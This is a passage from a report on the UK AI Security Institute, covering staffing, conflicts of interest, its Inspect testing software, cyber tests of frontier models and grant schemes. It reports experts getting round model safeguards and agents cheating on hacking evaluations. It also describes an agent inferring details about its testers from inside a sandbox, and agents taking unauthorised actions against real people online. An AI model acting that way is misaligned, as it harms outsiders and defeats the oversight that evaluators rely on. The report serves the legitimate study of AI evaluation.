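Rajkumar was an early loss. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he left the civil service in August 2024 after helping to set up AISI, the Bletchley summit and the AI Research Resource. He said he would keep working on AI but did not name an employer.

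A larger group left AISI in 2026. Irving, by then chief scientist, decided to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. In June he and several members of AISI's alignment team announced Resolution, a non-profit that will study how to make very advanced AI reliably follow human intentions. They founded it with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group, and hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. The founders concede that recruiting from the same small pool as everyone else may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. AISI also recruits from that pool. Irving said he would continue to advise AISI and encouraged others to apply for his job.

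AISI competes for staff with well-funded non-profits as well as companies. It is hard to establish how many employees have returned to industry. Of the leaders who left their posts in 2025 and 2026, Irving went to a non-profit, Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and the founding director, Ollie Ilott, took more senior jobs in government. Their choices are a poor guide to what young engineers do when their two-year appointments end.

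Turnover among AISI's managers began in August 2025, when Ilott was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT. Beaumont soon replaced him at AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the choice of an intelligence official as confirming the institute's focus on national security. Also in August, the prime minister made AISI's chief technology officer, Leung, his AI adviser, so AISI no longer had Leung's full attention. A year later Ilott moved again to run a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This taskforce is separate from AISI's 2023 predecessor.

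In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for two leaders of equal rank. The director, paid £100,000 to £162,500, would be in charge of policy, national security and operations, while a chief research officer would direct the science. For the second post, AISI asked for "a significant body of research work in frontier AI" (*Chief Research Officer*).

UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that in August the government named Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, had advised Sunak on AI when the government created the institute. Burnikell was head of safety in the Taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams as deputy director of its Research Unit, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

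Leung left her full-time posts at the end of September 2026, citing personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By November, Gal was also no longer a research director. Of the four research leaders Hogarth had named in May 2024, only Summerfield was still in his post.

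These changes left AISI with experienced managers but a gap in scientific leadership. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 30 November, as AISI's directors. By then, AISI had apparently still not announced a chief research officer. Burnikell's years in charge of the research teams should help in the meantime, but the June advertisement shows that AISI wanted a highly regarded researcher in the job. Such a person can question a company's scientists as an equal and attract other researchers, but a larger budget cannot quickly produce one.

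### Conflicts of interest

AISI tests the products of companies that used to employ some of its staff and may want to employ them again. Critics can reasonably ask whether these staff will judge the companies strictly, because a tester might own shares in a company, feel loyal to former colleagues there, or hope for a job.

Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic stake is the best precedent for handling recruits' shares in AI companies. He told the New York Times, in the article that The Star republished, that selling "wasn't a trivial decision" when he had a mortgage to pay. But the arrangement covered only him, and the department did not publish the details.

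For everyone else, DSIT relies on declarations. New starters go through a check for conflicts, and staff must declare any potential conflict as soon as they know of it. Line managers review the declarations and agree what to do about them. Senior civil servants must also complete a form every year, even if they have nothing to declare.

Outsiders can see little of the new director's financial interests. When DSIT appointed De Zoete to an earlier, part-time advisory job, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that he had described himself in March 2026 as an angel investor in over a hundred start-ups. Most of those firms may have nothing to do with frontier AI, and a small stake in a start-up is a much weaker conflict than an early holding in Anthropic. DSIT's annual report discloses a paid job he held with an outside company, but the table covers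 employment, not shareholdings, so readers cannot use it to check whether any of his investments would gain or lose from AISI's findings.

Separate rules on business appointments cover people who leave. They are meant to stop former officials and their new employers from gaining an unfair advantage through inside knowledge, and they apply for up to two years after a senior civil servant leaves and up to one year for more junior staff. The Taskforce promised in 2023 that its appointees would be subject to them. Inside knowledge matters a great deal at AISI because a researcher may study one company's unreleased model and then receive an offer from its rival.

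DSIT received 33 applications under these rules in 2025–26, from all parts of the department. It approved every one, attached conditions to 12, and recorded no breaches. The 12 included 7 of the 10 applications from senior staff and 5 of the 23 from lower grades. It is unclear how DSIT would classify a level 7 researcher, who earns as much as a director but has a base salary well below a director's minimum. If it goes by base salary, some of the people who know most about companies' unreleased models would come under the shorter limit.

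The rules deal reasonably well with secrets that staff might take to a competitor, but do much less about how testers behave before they leave. Someone who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to go easy on its model now, and restrictions on using inside knowledge don't remove that reason if the department still approves the job. The two-year appointments that helped AISI recruit quickly make the problem worse, because many of its specialists must always be thinking about their next employer.

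Testers looking for a job at an AI company also have a reason to be tough on its models, since companies hire red-teamers for their skill at finding flaws. AISI's results show no sign of leniency. The Star reported that its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including models from Anthropic and Google, and that the red team broke OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Outsiders can't verify much of this, because AISI shares a good deal of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

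The rules therefore answer only part of the objection. Fuller disclosure would be a better remedy than a ban on recruits from AI companies, which would have excluded Leung and Irving when few other people have the necessary experience. AISI could publish its leaders' financial interests and the number of its researchers who go to work for companies whose models it tests. Parliament could then judge the conflicts for itself, instead of relying on a permanent secretary's assurance as MPs had to in 2023.

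## Testing software and model tests, 2024 to 2026

AISI's first researchers built Inspect to run the same test on many companies' models and compare the results. AISI released it as open-source software in May 2024 and had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Any government can download Inspect for free, but it does not include most of what AISI needed to produce the Mythos result.

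### How an Inspect evaluation works

An evaluation in Inspect is a "task" that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. AISI's current user guide, *Inspect*, has short examples of each.

The dataset contains problems, each with an input, which is the prompt for the model, and a target, which is the right answer or guidance for marking. The solver produces a response to each problem. In the simplest case it sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, but it can also be an agent, a program that lets the model use tools over many turns. The scorer marks the response against the target. It can check for matching text if there is one exact answer, and it uses a model to mark answers that could be correct in many forms.

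Because these parts are separate, a tester can put the same questions to a rival company's model by changing only the model's name in the command. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers.

Hacking exercises need the model to work as an agent. In a "capture the flag" exercise, testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system for the model to find. The solver gives the model a command line. The model chooses a command, reads the result and repeats this until it submits an answer. One of AISI's examples limits the model to three answers and the whole conversation to 30 messages, which caps the cost of a stuck agent. The scorer passes the attempt if the submitted answer contains the flag.

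An agent that can run code could damage the tester's own computers. Inspect therefore runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect and the model stay outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the model's commands into it. Testers choose how strictly to limit the model's tools, how strongly to isolate the sandbox from the machine it runs on, and how much internet access to give it. A container, which starts quickly and shares the host machine's operating system, is enough for many tests. For high-risk tests, AISI offers virtual machines, which imitate separate computers.

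An agent in a sandbox can still learn more than the sandbox's owners expect. In April 2026 AISI tested an open-source agent in a sandbox and found that it could name the institute, infer the identity of one of the human operators and reconstruct a timeline of some of the research.

Inspect also saves a log of each run, so another team can read what the model did and check the marking without repeating the test. The logs matter because a score can hide a lot. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may behave differently, and that agent tests depend on so much other software that bugs are likely. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which a scorer can miss if it only checks whether the model got the flag.

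### From one question to a score

One of the small datasets that come with Inspect tests cybersecurity advice. It includes a question about which attributes to set for strong security on cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. The target answer is "secure samesite and httponly".

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester might ask it this question ten times. If the marking model passes nine answers that name all three attributes and fails one that leaves an attribute out, the model's average for the question is 0.9.

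Now suppose the whole test has five questions, and the model attempts each one ten times, getting 10, 9, 6, 3 and 2 attempts right. According to AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect first averages the attempts at each question, then averages across the questions. The question averages are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so the score is 60%.

The standard error measures how far that score might have differed if the tester had picked other questions of the same kind. It is the standard deviation of the question averages, here 0.354, divided by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 0.158, or about 16 percentage points. A rough 95% range is two standard errors either side of the score, from 28% to 92%, though even this range is too narrow with so few questions.

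Treating the 50 answers as 50 separate questions would give a standard error of 7 points, which is too low because a tester can't learn how the model would handle a question on passwords by asking about cookies ten times. Anthropic recommends calculating the standard error from the average for each question, and notes that Inspect does this correctly. With 100 questions that varied as much as these five, the standard error calculated this way would fall to 3.5 points.

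The same 50 answers also produce a perfect score on another common measure, pass@10, the share of questions the model solved at least once in ten attempts. Pass rates like this are the main statistics AISI reports from its pre-deployment testing. They suit questions about attackers, who can usually try again and need to succeed only once. A customer who relies on the model's advice would care more about the 60%. Readers of any evaluation need to know how many attempts the model had.

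### Why AISI built its own tools, and who uses them

When AISI published Inspect, Ian Hogarth argued that AI testing needed coordination across borders and institutions, and that open-source software could help academics, companies and governments achieve it (AI Security Institute). JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, made a similar argument. He also founded Meridian Labs, which now develops the software with AISI.

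AISI had a more practical reason for building its own sandboxes. It found no existing product that was secure and flexible enough and could also run on a large scale. Some products, for example, could run Python code safely but blocked access to the internet or the file system, which a realistic hacking test may need.

In November 2024 AISI released Inspect Evals, a shared library of dozens of ready-made evaluations that now has more than 200. It released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 and ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping AI agents under human control, that October. Another addition, Inspect Cyber, is a framework for building hacking exercises. In 2026 AISI added tools for reading transcripts and a tool called optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. Inspect can now also run commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

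Inspect changes quickly, so testers who want others to reproduce a result need to record which version they used. The release of 20 May 2026 was number 0.3.224 and was still labelled "beta", according to the package listing for AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026). Its MIT licence lets anyone use and modify the software at no charge.

Several of AISI's closest counterparts use these tools. AISI helped CAISI, the American evaluator, and two research groups, METR and Apollo Research, adopt the sandboxes. Apollo gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, saying some features "would take us months to build ourselves" (AISI). METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the main software.

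AISI chose these endorsements for its own announcement, but Apollo's decision to abandon working software is good evidence of Inspect's quality. The evidence that AI companies use Inspect is weaker. AISI said in June 2026 that companies had used it, but did not name any of the large developers or the "other government institutions" that had adopted it.

### More than 30 models

AISI focuses on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable existing models. In May 2024 it published its first technical results, from tests of publicly available models in April. By then it had also tested one frontier model before the model's release. Later that year it worked with the American institute to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

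*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025. That total is now a year old, and AISI has since tested several more, including Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3, which it tested with CAISI. The number of models is only a loose measure of output, since a quick check and a long investigation each count as one.

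AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, combined two years of these results. Testers usually repeated each task ten times per model. They found steep improvement almost everywhere:

- In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of hacking tasks suitable for an apprentice. Two years later the best managed 50%, and one model had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.
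- Success on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.
- Models overtook biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions in 2024, and later beat them by 60%.

The last figure is relative. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%.

AISI also ran studies with human participants, which are slower and more expensive than automated tests but measure more directly what people can do with a model. Non-experts who used frontier models to write plans for a laboratory procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (95% range 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. A feasible plan does not guarantee a successful experiment, but AISI also reported that novices had succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

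Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it published many results without names because the report was about trends rather than particular developers.

### How long safeguards held

AISI tests safeguards by asking experts to get round them, and the time this takes is a useful measure of how strong the safeguards are. The experts have succeeded against every system they have tested. For two leading models released six months apart, defeating the protections against biological misuse took them 10 minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

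The seven hours AISI's experts needed is not long for a determined group, but AISI expected a novice to need far longer. The improvement was also uneven. Some recent models were quick to break, and many of those with strong protection against biological misuse had much weaker protection in other areas. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them. If so, telling developers where their safeguards fail is worthwhile, because they can improve them.

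### The tests of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to link many steps across several machines.

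AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The steps run from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Mythos, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The other models had either five attempts at that limit or none. Testers measure how much work a model does in tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes.

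Mythos completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the network's office computing section, so the attempt showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

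With three successes in ten attempts, Mythos's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, if the attempts were independent. But even one success is enough to show that Mythos could complete the attack.

AISI soon received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Chance alone could explain the rise from three to six, but the first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. This suggests that evaluators need to test updated versions of existing models as well as new models.

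The simulated company was an easy target. It had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Its staff are now building ranges with active defences.

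Evaluators need harder tests. By May 2026 Mythos and GPT-5.5 could solve nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking exercises. Only six of those tasks would take a human eight hours or more, which is too few to show where the newest models begin to fail. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both new models then improved faster than that trend.

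### What large agent tests cost

The Mythos result depended on a large token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator whose funding covered only 10 million tokens per attempt would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more widely at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, testing up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with token budgets mostly 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Larger budgets raised scores considerably in hacking, mathematics and some software work, and newer models gained more from them than older ones. Tests with a small fixed budget can therefore miss a growing share of what the best models can do. The extra tokens made little difference on a set of medical questions, so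 larger budgets are not always worth using.

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60 (AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Testing a model costs more because it involves running many tasks several times. The hacking suite that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 tasks. Five attempts at each would make 355 runs and cost about $3,600 per model at the average price, roughly a week's pay for one of AISI's best-paid researchers.

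Research on testing methods costs more. In the main part of their study, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on 398 tasks, ten times each, for a total of 23,880 attempts. At $10 per attempt, this would have cost about $240,000, or £180,000. The real figure may be quite different, because most of these were not hacking tasks and AISI may not pay the normal price for every model. Still, £180,000 is less than 0.3% of a £66 million budget.

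Testing costs are likely to rise as models take on longer work. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI estimates that a task that would take a person a week needs billions of tokens. At the average price of its earlier runs, one billion tokens would cost at least $200, and a test needs many attempts. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would help small evaluators most.

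### AISI's computing

AISI has priority access to the AI Research Resource and the government's supercomputing programme, a combined investment of more than £1.5 billion. The machines include Isambard-AI in Bristol, the UK's most powerful supercomputer. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reported that the machine went from first plans to first calculations in two years, while projects of that size usually take four to five.

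Much of AISI's testing does not need a supercomputer. When its staff test a closed model, the model normally runs on the developer's machines, and AISI needs only enough computing power for the sandboxes and simulated networks. But an evaluator that wants full control over a large open-weight model has to run it itself. Research on a model's internal workings also requires direct access to the model.

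The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the £1.5 billion value of the shared machines on its website but not how many hours its researchers receive, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing AISI uses. Another government could probably test closed models with a modest cloud computing contract. It would need much more computing power to study the largest open models, but renting it when needed would be cheaper than building a supercomputer.

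### What free software leaves out

Inspect saves a new evaluator months of engineering. If building something similar took five engineers six months, at a full cost of £200,000 per person per year, using Inspect would save £500,000. That is less than 1% of AISI's annual budget but a tenth of a £5 million annual budget, so the free software is most valuable to small institutes. It also lets them start sooner and compare results more easily with Britain and the United States, because they can run tests in the same way.

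In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems around Inspect. It covers running evaluations, isolating them, managing connections to model providers, providing workspaces for researchers, and hosting large open models. AISI suggested that other organisations could use it as a plan for "building their own AISI".

The plan does not include AISI's private tests. The 200 evaluations in the shared library are mostly public benchmarks, whose answers may be in a developer's training data. AISI's two main sets of chemistry and biology questions, with more than 280 questions each, are private. AISI wrote in November 2024 that its evaluation suites had taken thousands of hours to build. If that means between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, it is roughly one to six years of work for one person, which even a small institute could manage. But institutes also have to build new tests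 as models improve and the old ones become too easy. AISI could reduce this work by sharing private tests with governments it trusts.

Qualified experts are harder to find than the funding to pay them. AISI used experts with PhDs to set the standard for its biology and chemistry questions, and it timed human hackers on more than a third of its narrower hacking tasks. Some tests draw on secret intelligence about weapons or attackers, so the people who write them need security clearance. A country with few such specialists will struggle to write these tests, whatever software it uses.

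Evaluators also need good judgement about how to run a test, which the software does not supply. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI hacking evaluation took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not a sandbox escape. A less experienced evaluator with the same tools could easily make the same mistake, and might take longer than AISI did to notice it.

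An evaluator also needs models to test, and Inspect does not provide access to unreleased ones. When AISI tested Mythos in April 2026, CAISI was the only other government evaluator that could have done so. The institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore could have installed Inspect, but they had no access to the model.

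## Grants to outside researchers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, AISI has also funded outside researchers through three grant schemes: the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. In its *Grants Manager* job advertisement, AISI put their combined funding in 2025 at over £34 million. Companies, charities and other governments supplied a large part of that, so Britain spent less than the total.

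### The Systemic Safety Grants

At an AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for the first grant scheme. The money was for research on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting society from the effects of AI rather than making the models themselves safer. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* contrasts an ordinary evaluation, which might show that a model can help with a cyberattack, with systemic research, which would study how well a country's critical infrastructure could withstand one. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives another example, limiting the spread of fake images through the platforms that carry them.

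The new Labour government opened applications that October. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, it first offered £4 million for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each and kept the rest for later phases. The early awards were meant to be exploratory, and AISI planned to invite larger bids afterwards.

Under the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, project leaders had to be based in Britain but could work for a university, business, charity or public body. Foreign researchers could help lead a project, and up to 30% of its cost could go to partners abroad. The institute reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random because it expected a large number of applications.

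The grant competition received over 300 applications. Two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, ran it, and more than 150 outside reviewers reduced the field to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20, so fewer than 7% of applicants succeeded. The £4 million budget would have covered the maximum award for all 20, but AISI spent less if some projects asked for less.

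The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the winners, who included Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham. He proposed ways to investigate AI failures and learn from them. A team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology studied how AI can work out where someone took a photograph, and how to protect people's privacy from this use of AI. Three researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, examined how AI-generated disinformation after a security incident could lead to public disorder.

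The Turing project probably led to a published report. In February 2026 the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security urged ministers to prepare a response strategy for AI-enabled disinformation after events such as terror attacks (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). The centre had found AI-driven information threats in at least 15 major crises worldwide between July 2024 and December 2025 (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). The subject matches the grant, and Sam Stockwell, one of the three grant holders, works at the centre. The count suggests that such disinformation is now common, but doesn't measure its effect on events.

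The 20 projects were meant to produce findings within about a year. AISI does not seem to have published an overall assessment of them, so it is hard to say what the £4 million achieved. One of AISI's tests of success was whether the projects would identify good subjects for larger grants in a second phase. AISI has apparently never opened that phase, so the £8.5 million is a poor guide to what researchers received.

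### The Challenge Fund

AISI launched the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, three weeks after changing its name. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers presented the fund as part of the institute's "renewed security focus". Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* listed four themes: safeguards (preventing misuse), control (keeping AI systems under human supervision), alignment (making them act as people intend) and societal resilience.

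Universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, listed grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

AISI ran the selection itself and designed it to be quick. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which AISI aimed to assess within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spent about two weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, and were due a decision within four weeks of submitting the full version. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the whole process would take eight to ten weeks.

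AISI had received over a hundred applications by June 2025, and it closed the fund on 1 August. It does not seem to have published the number of awards, the winners' names or any results. The £5 million could have paid for 25 projects at the maximum award or 100 at the minimum. AISI's total for all three schemes is £34 million. If the Alignment Project accounts for £27 million of that, about £7 million remains for the other two schemes, which had £9 million between them, so AISI may have awarded less than ministers announced.

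### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and nine partners. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named them as:

- the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research
- two British public funders, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)
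- two companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic
- three private funders, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

Researchers anywhere could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and the funders would consider larger requests. Universities and non-profits would receive ordinary grants, while companies might receive investment in exchange for shares. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with the organisation hosting the project, so most PhD students could not lead one.

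AISI advised applicants to plan for 6 to 24 months in general, but for only 4 to 6 months if AISI was paying, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI gave no reason for the difference. Government departments work to annual budgets, which makes long commitments difficult, and partners' money may have been useful partly because it could be committed for longer.

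More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and again gave each a research sponsor. A separate panel then judged the full proposals, so that sponsors would not assess work they had helped to write. In February 2026 AISI announced 60 awards to projects in eight countries. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, about the same proportion as in the Systemic Safety Grants.

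The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it has hidden aims.

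The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is whether designers could influence an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which is impossible with human employees.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a standard optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimiser that follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test it at a larger scale. If it works, developers might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

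Results from these projects are not yet known. A 24-month project that began in February 2026 would finish in early 2028.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its research priorities. AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the start of the assessment, and advisers do not sit on the selection board. But when AISI announced LawZero's award, it did not mention the connection or explain how it had handled it.

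### Who paid for the Alignment Project

AISI announced another £12 million along with the awards. Six partners joined at the same time: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the amount of OpenAI's contribution, the only one of the six that has been published.

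| Part of the funding | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, July 2025 | over £15m | AISI and nine partners, individual shares not stated |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | £5.6m | OpenAI |
| Rest of the February increase | about £6.4m | Microsoft and others, individual shares not stated |
| **Total** | **over £27m** | |

OpenAI thus supplied about a fifth of the total. AISI's own share is unknown, but it must be well below £27 million. The "more than £15 million for grants" on AISI's website may also include partners' money, since it matches the sum that AISI and its partners announced at the launch.

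AWS also promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. It is unclear whether the launch figure included them. Researchers can use the credits to run large experiments but not to pay salaries, and the credits probably cost AWS less than their face value.

The average award is £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects), more than twice the maximum in either of the other schemes. That would employ a little over two researchers for a year, at a full cost of £200,000 each. If the £27 million includes £5 million of credits, the average cash award is about £367,000.

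Both averages are based on the assumption that the first round used all the money. In February ministers described the £27 million as available and promised a second round that summer, which implied that some of it might be left. By June the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. The second round did not open as planned. By August AISI was saying in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

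The project was large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the launch sum, about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Open Philanthropy was the biggest charitable funder of such work and Transformer's main funder. The comparison slightly overstates the British scheme's relative size, because it sets a sum for projects lasting up to two years against a single year's spending. ARIA had already committed £59 million to a related programme, Safeguarded AI.

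### Why an evaluator gives grants

Grants let AISI use researchers who would not join the civil service. Bergemann and Morris hold senior chairs at American universities and are unlikely to give them up for a two-year appointment in London, and AISI doesn't need them full-time. A few hundred thousand pounds pays for part of their time, and the work of their younger colleagues, on a question AISI wants answered.

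A competition can also bring in people AISI has never heard of. In the guide to the Systemic Safety Grants, AISI said it wanted to fund groups it knew little about or had underestimated. The 60 alignment awards went to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists.

Over several years, grants could give AISI more people to recruit from. They can pay for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, and the regular calls between grant holders and their sponsors help AISI see who is good. But AISI does not seem to have reported how many grant holders or their students it later hired, and AI companies can offer the same people higher salaries. The public still benefits if they do safety research elsewhere, but AISI gains less than if it had hired them.

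Other evaluators can share these benefits without building their own grants offices. The Canadian and Australian institutes, for example, backed a competition that AISI ran.

Grants cannot replace AISI's own testers. Outside researchers normally lack AISI's access to unreleased models and secret intelligence, and ministers may need an answer about a new model within days.

### Objections to the schemes

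The Challenge Fund originally paid nothing until a project was complete, which is hard on small organisations with salaries to pay. After applicants complained, AISI switched to monthly payments, still in arrears, and published clearer guidance on costs, as it explained in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. It also kept first applications short, but applying still took a lot of work. If each of the 800 expressions of interest for the Alignment Project took two days to write, applicants spent 1,600 days on them, or about seven working years, and more than nine in ten received no funding.

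The schemes also take up AISI staff time. If a sponsor spent two days on each of the 101 shortlisted alignment proposals, that would take about 200 days, nearly a year's work for one researcher. Monthly calls with 60 teams would add to that. AISI has administrators to run the schemes, but only its technical staff, who are the hardest to recruit, can judge and guide the research.

Grants are also slow compared with AI development. Ministers announced the Systemic Safety Grants in May 2024, researchers were due their money the following February, and the projects then needed about a year. Over those 21 months, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete in AISI's tests doubled at least twice. A study of a particular model would have been out of date before it appeared. The delay matters less for research on incentives or the mathematics of training, which could apply to models that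 do not exist yet. AISI's faster selection process also helps, and AISI can give urgent questions to its own staff.

Company money raises a more serious concern because AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both support its largest grant scheme. A funder might favour research useful to its own products or discourage publication of awkward findings, and AISI might hesitate to offend a company that pays for its programme. OpenAI said its contribution would only increase the number of teams AISI could support and would not influence which ones were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

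AISI separates sponsors from judges, which gives some support to that assurance. However, its 2025 rules let some funders add their own scoring of applications and left limits on publication to be decided case by case, depending partly on the funder. Readers need to know who funded a project to judge how independent it was, and AISI did not say who funded each of the three projects it described in February. The companies' money probably gives them little influence over AISI's testing. AISI depends on them far more for access to unreleased models, which it would need even without their funding.

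The grants have also moved away from harm to society and towards security. The 2024 systemic grants paid for work on misinformation, privacy and the effects of automation on workers. Societal resilience was one of four themes in the Challenge Fund, and the Alignment Project is about the behaviour of AI systems. The Alignment Project received nearly seven times as much money as the systemic grants.

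That ratio exaggerates the change in AISI's own priorities, because partners gave much of the £27 million specifically for alignment. The older scheme also funded security projects, including one at Oxford on the safety of AI agents that operate computers. Alignment research may also protect the public from serious harm, if it succeeds. But it won't help a hospital use a chatbot safely or a union prepare its members for automation, and AISI funded work on both problems in 2025. The missing second phase is the clearest sign that research on such problems has become less important to AISI, since ministers had already announced the money for it.

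## A new government keeps the institute, July 2024 to December 2025

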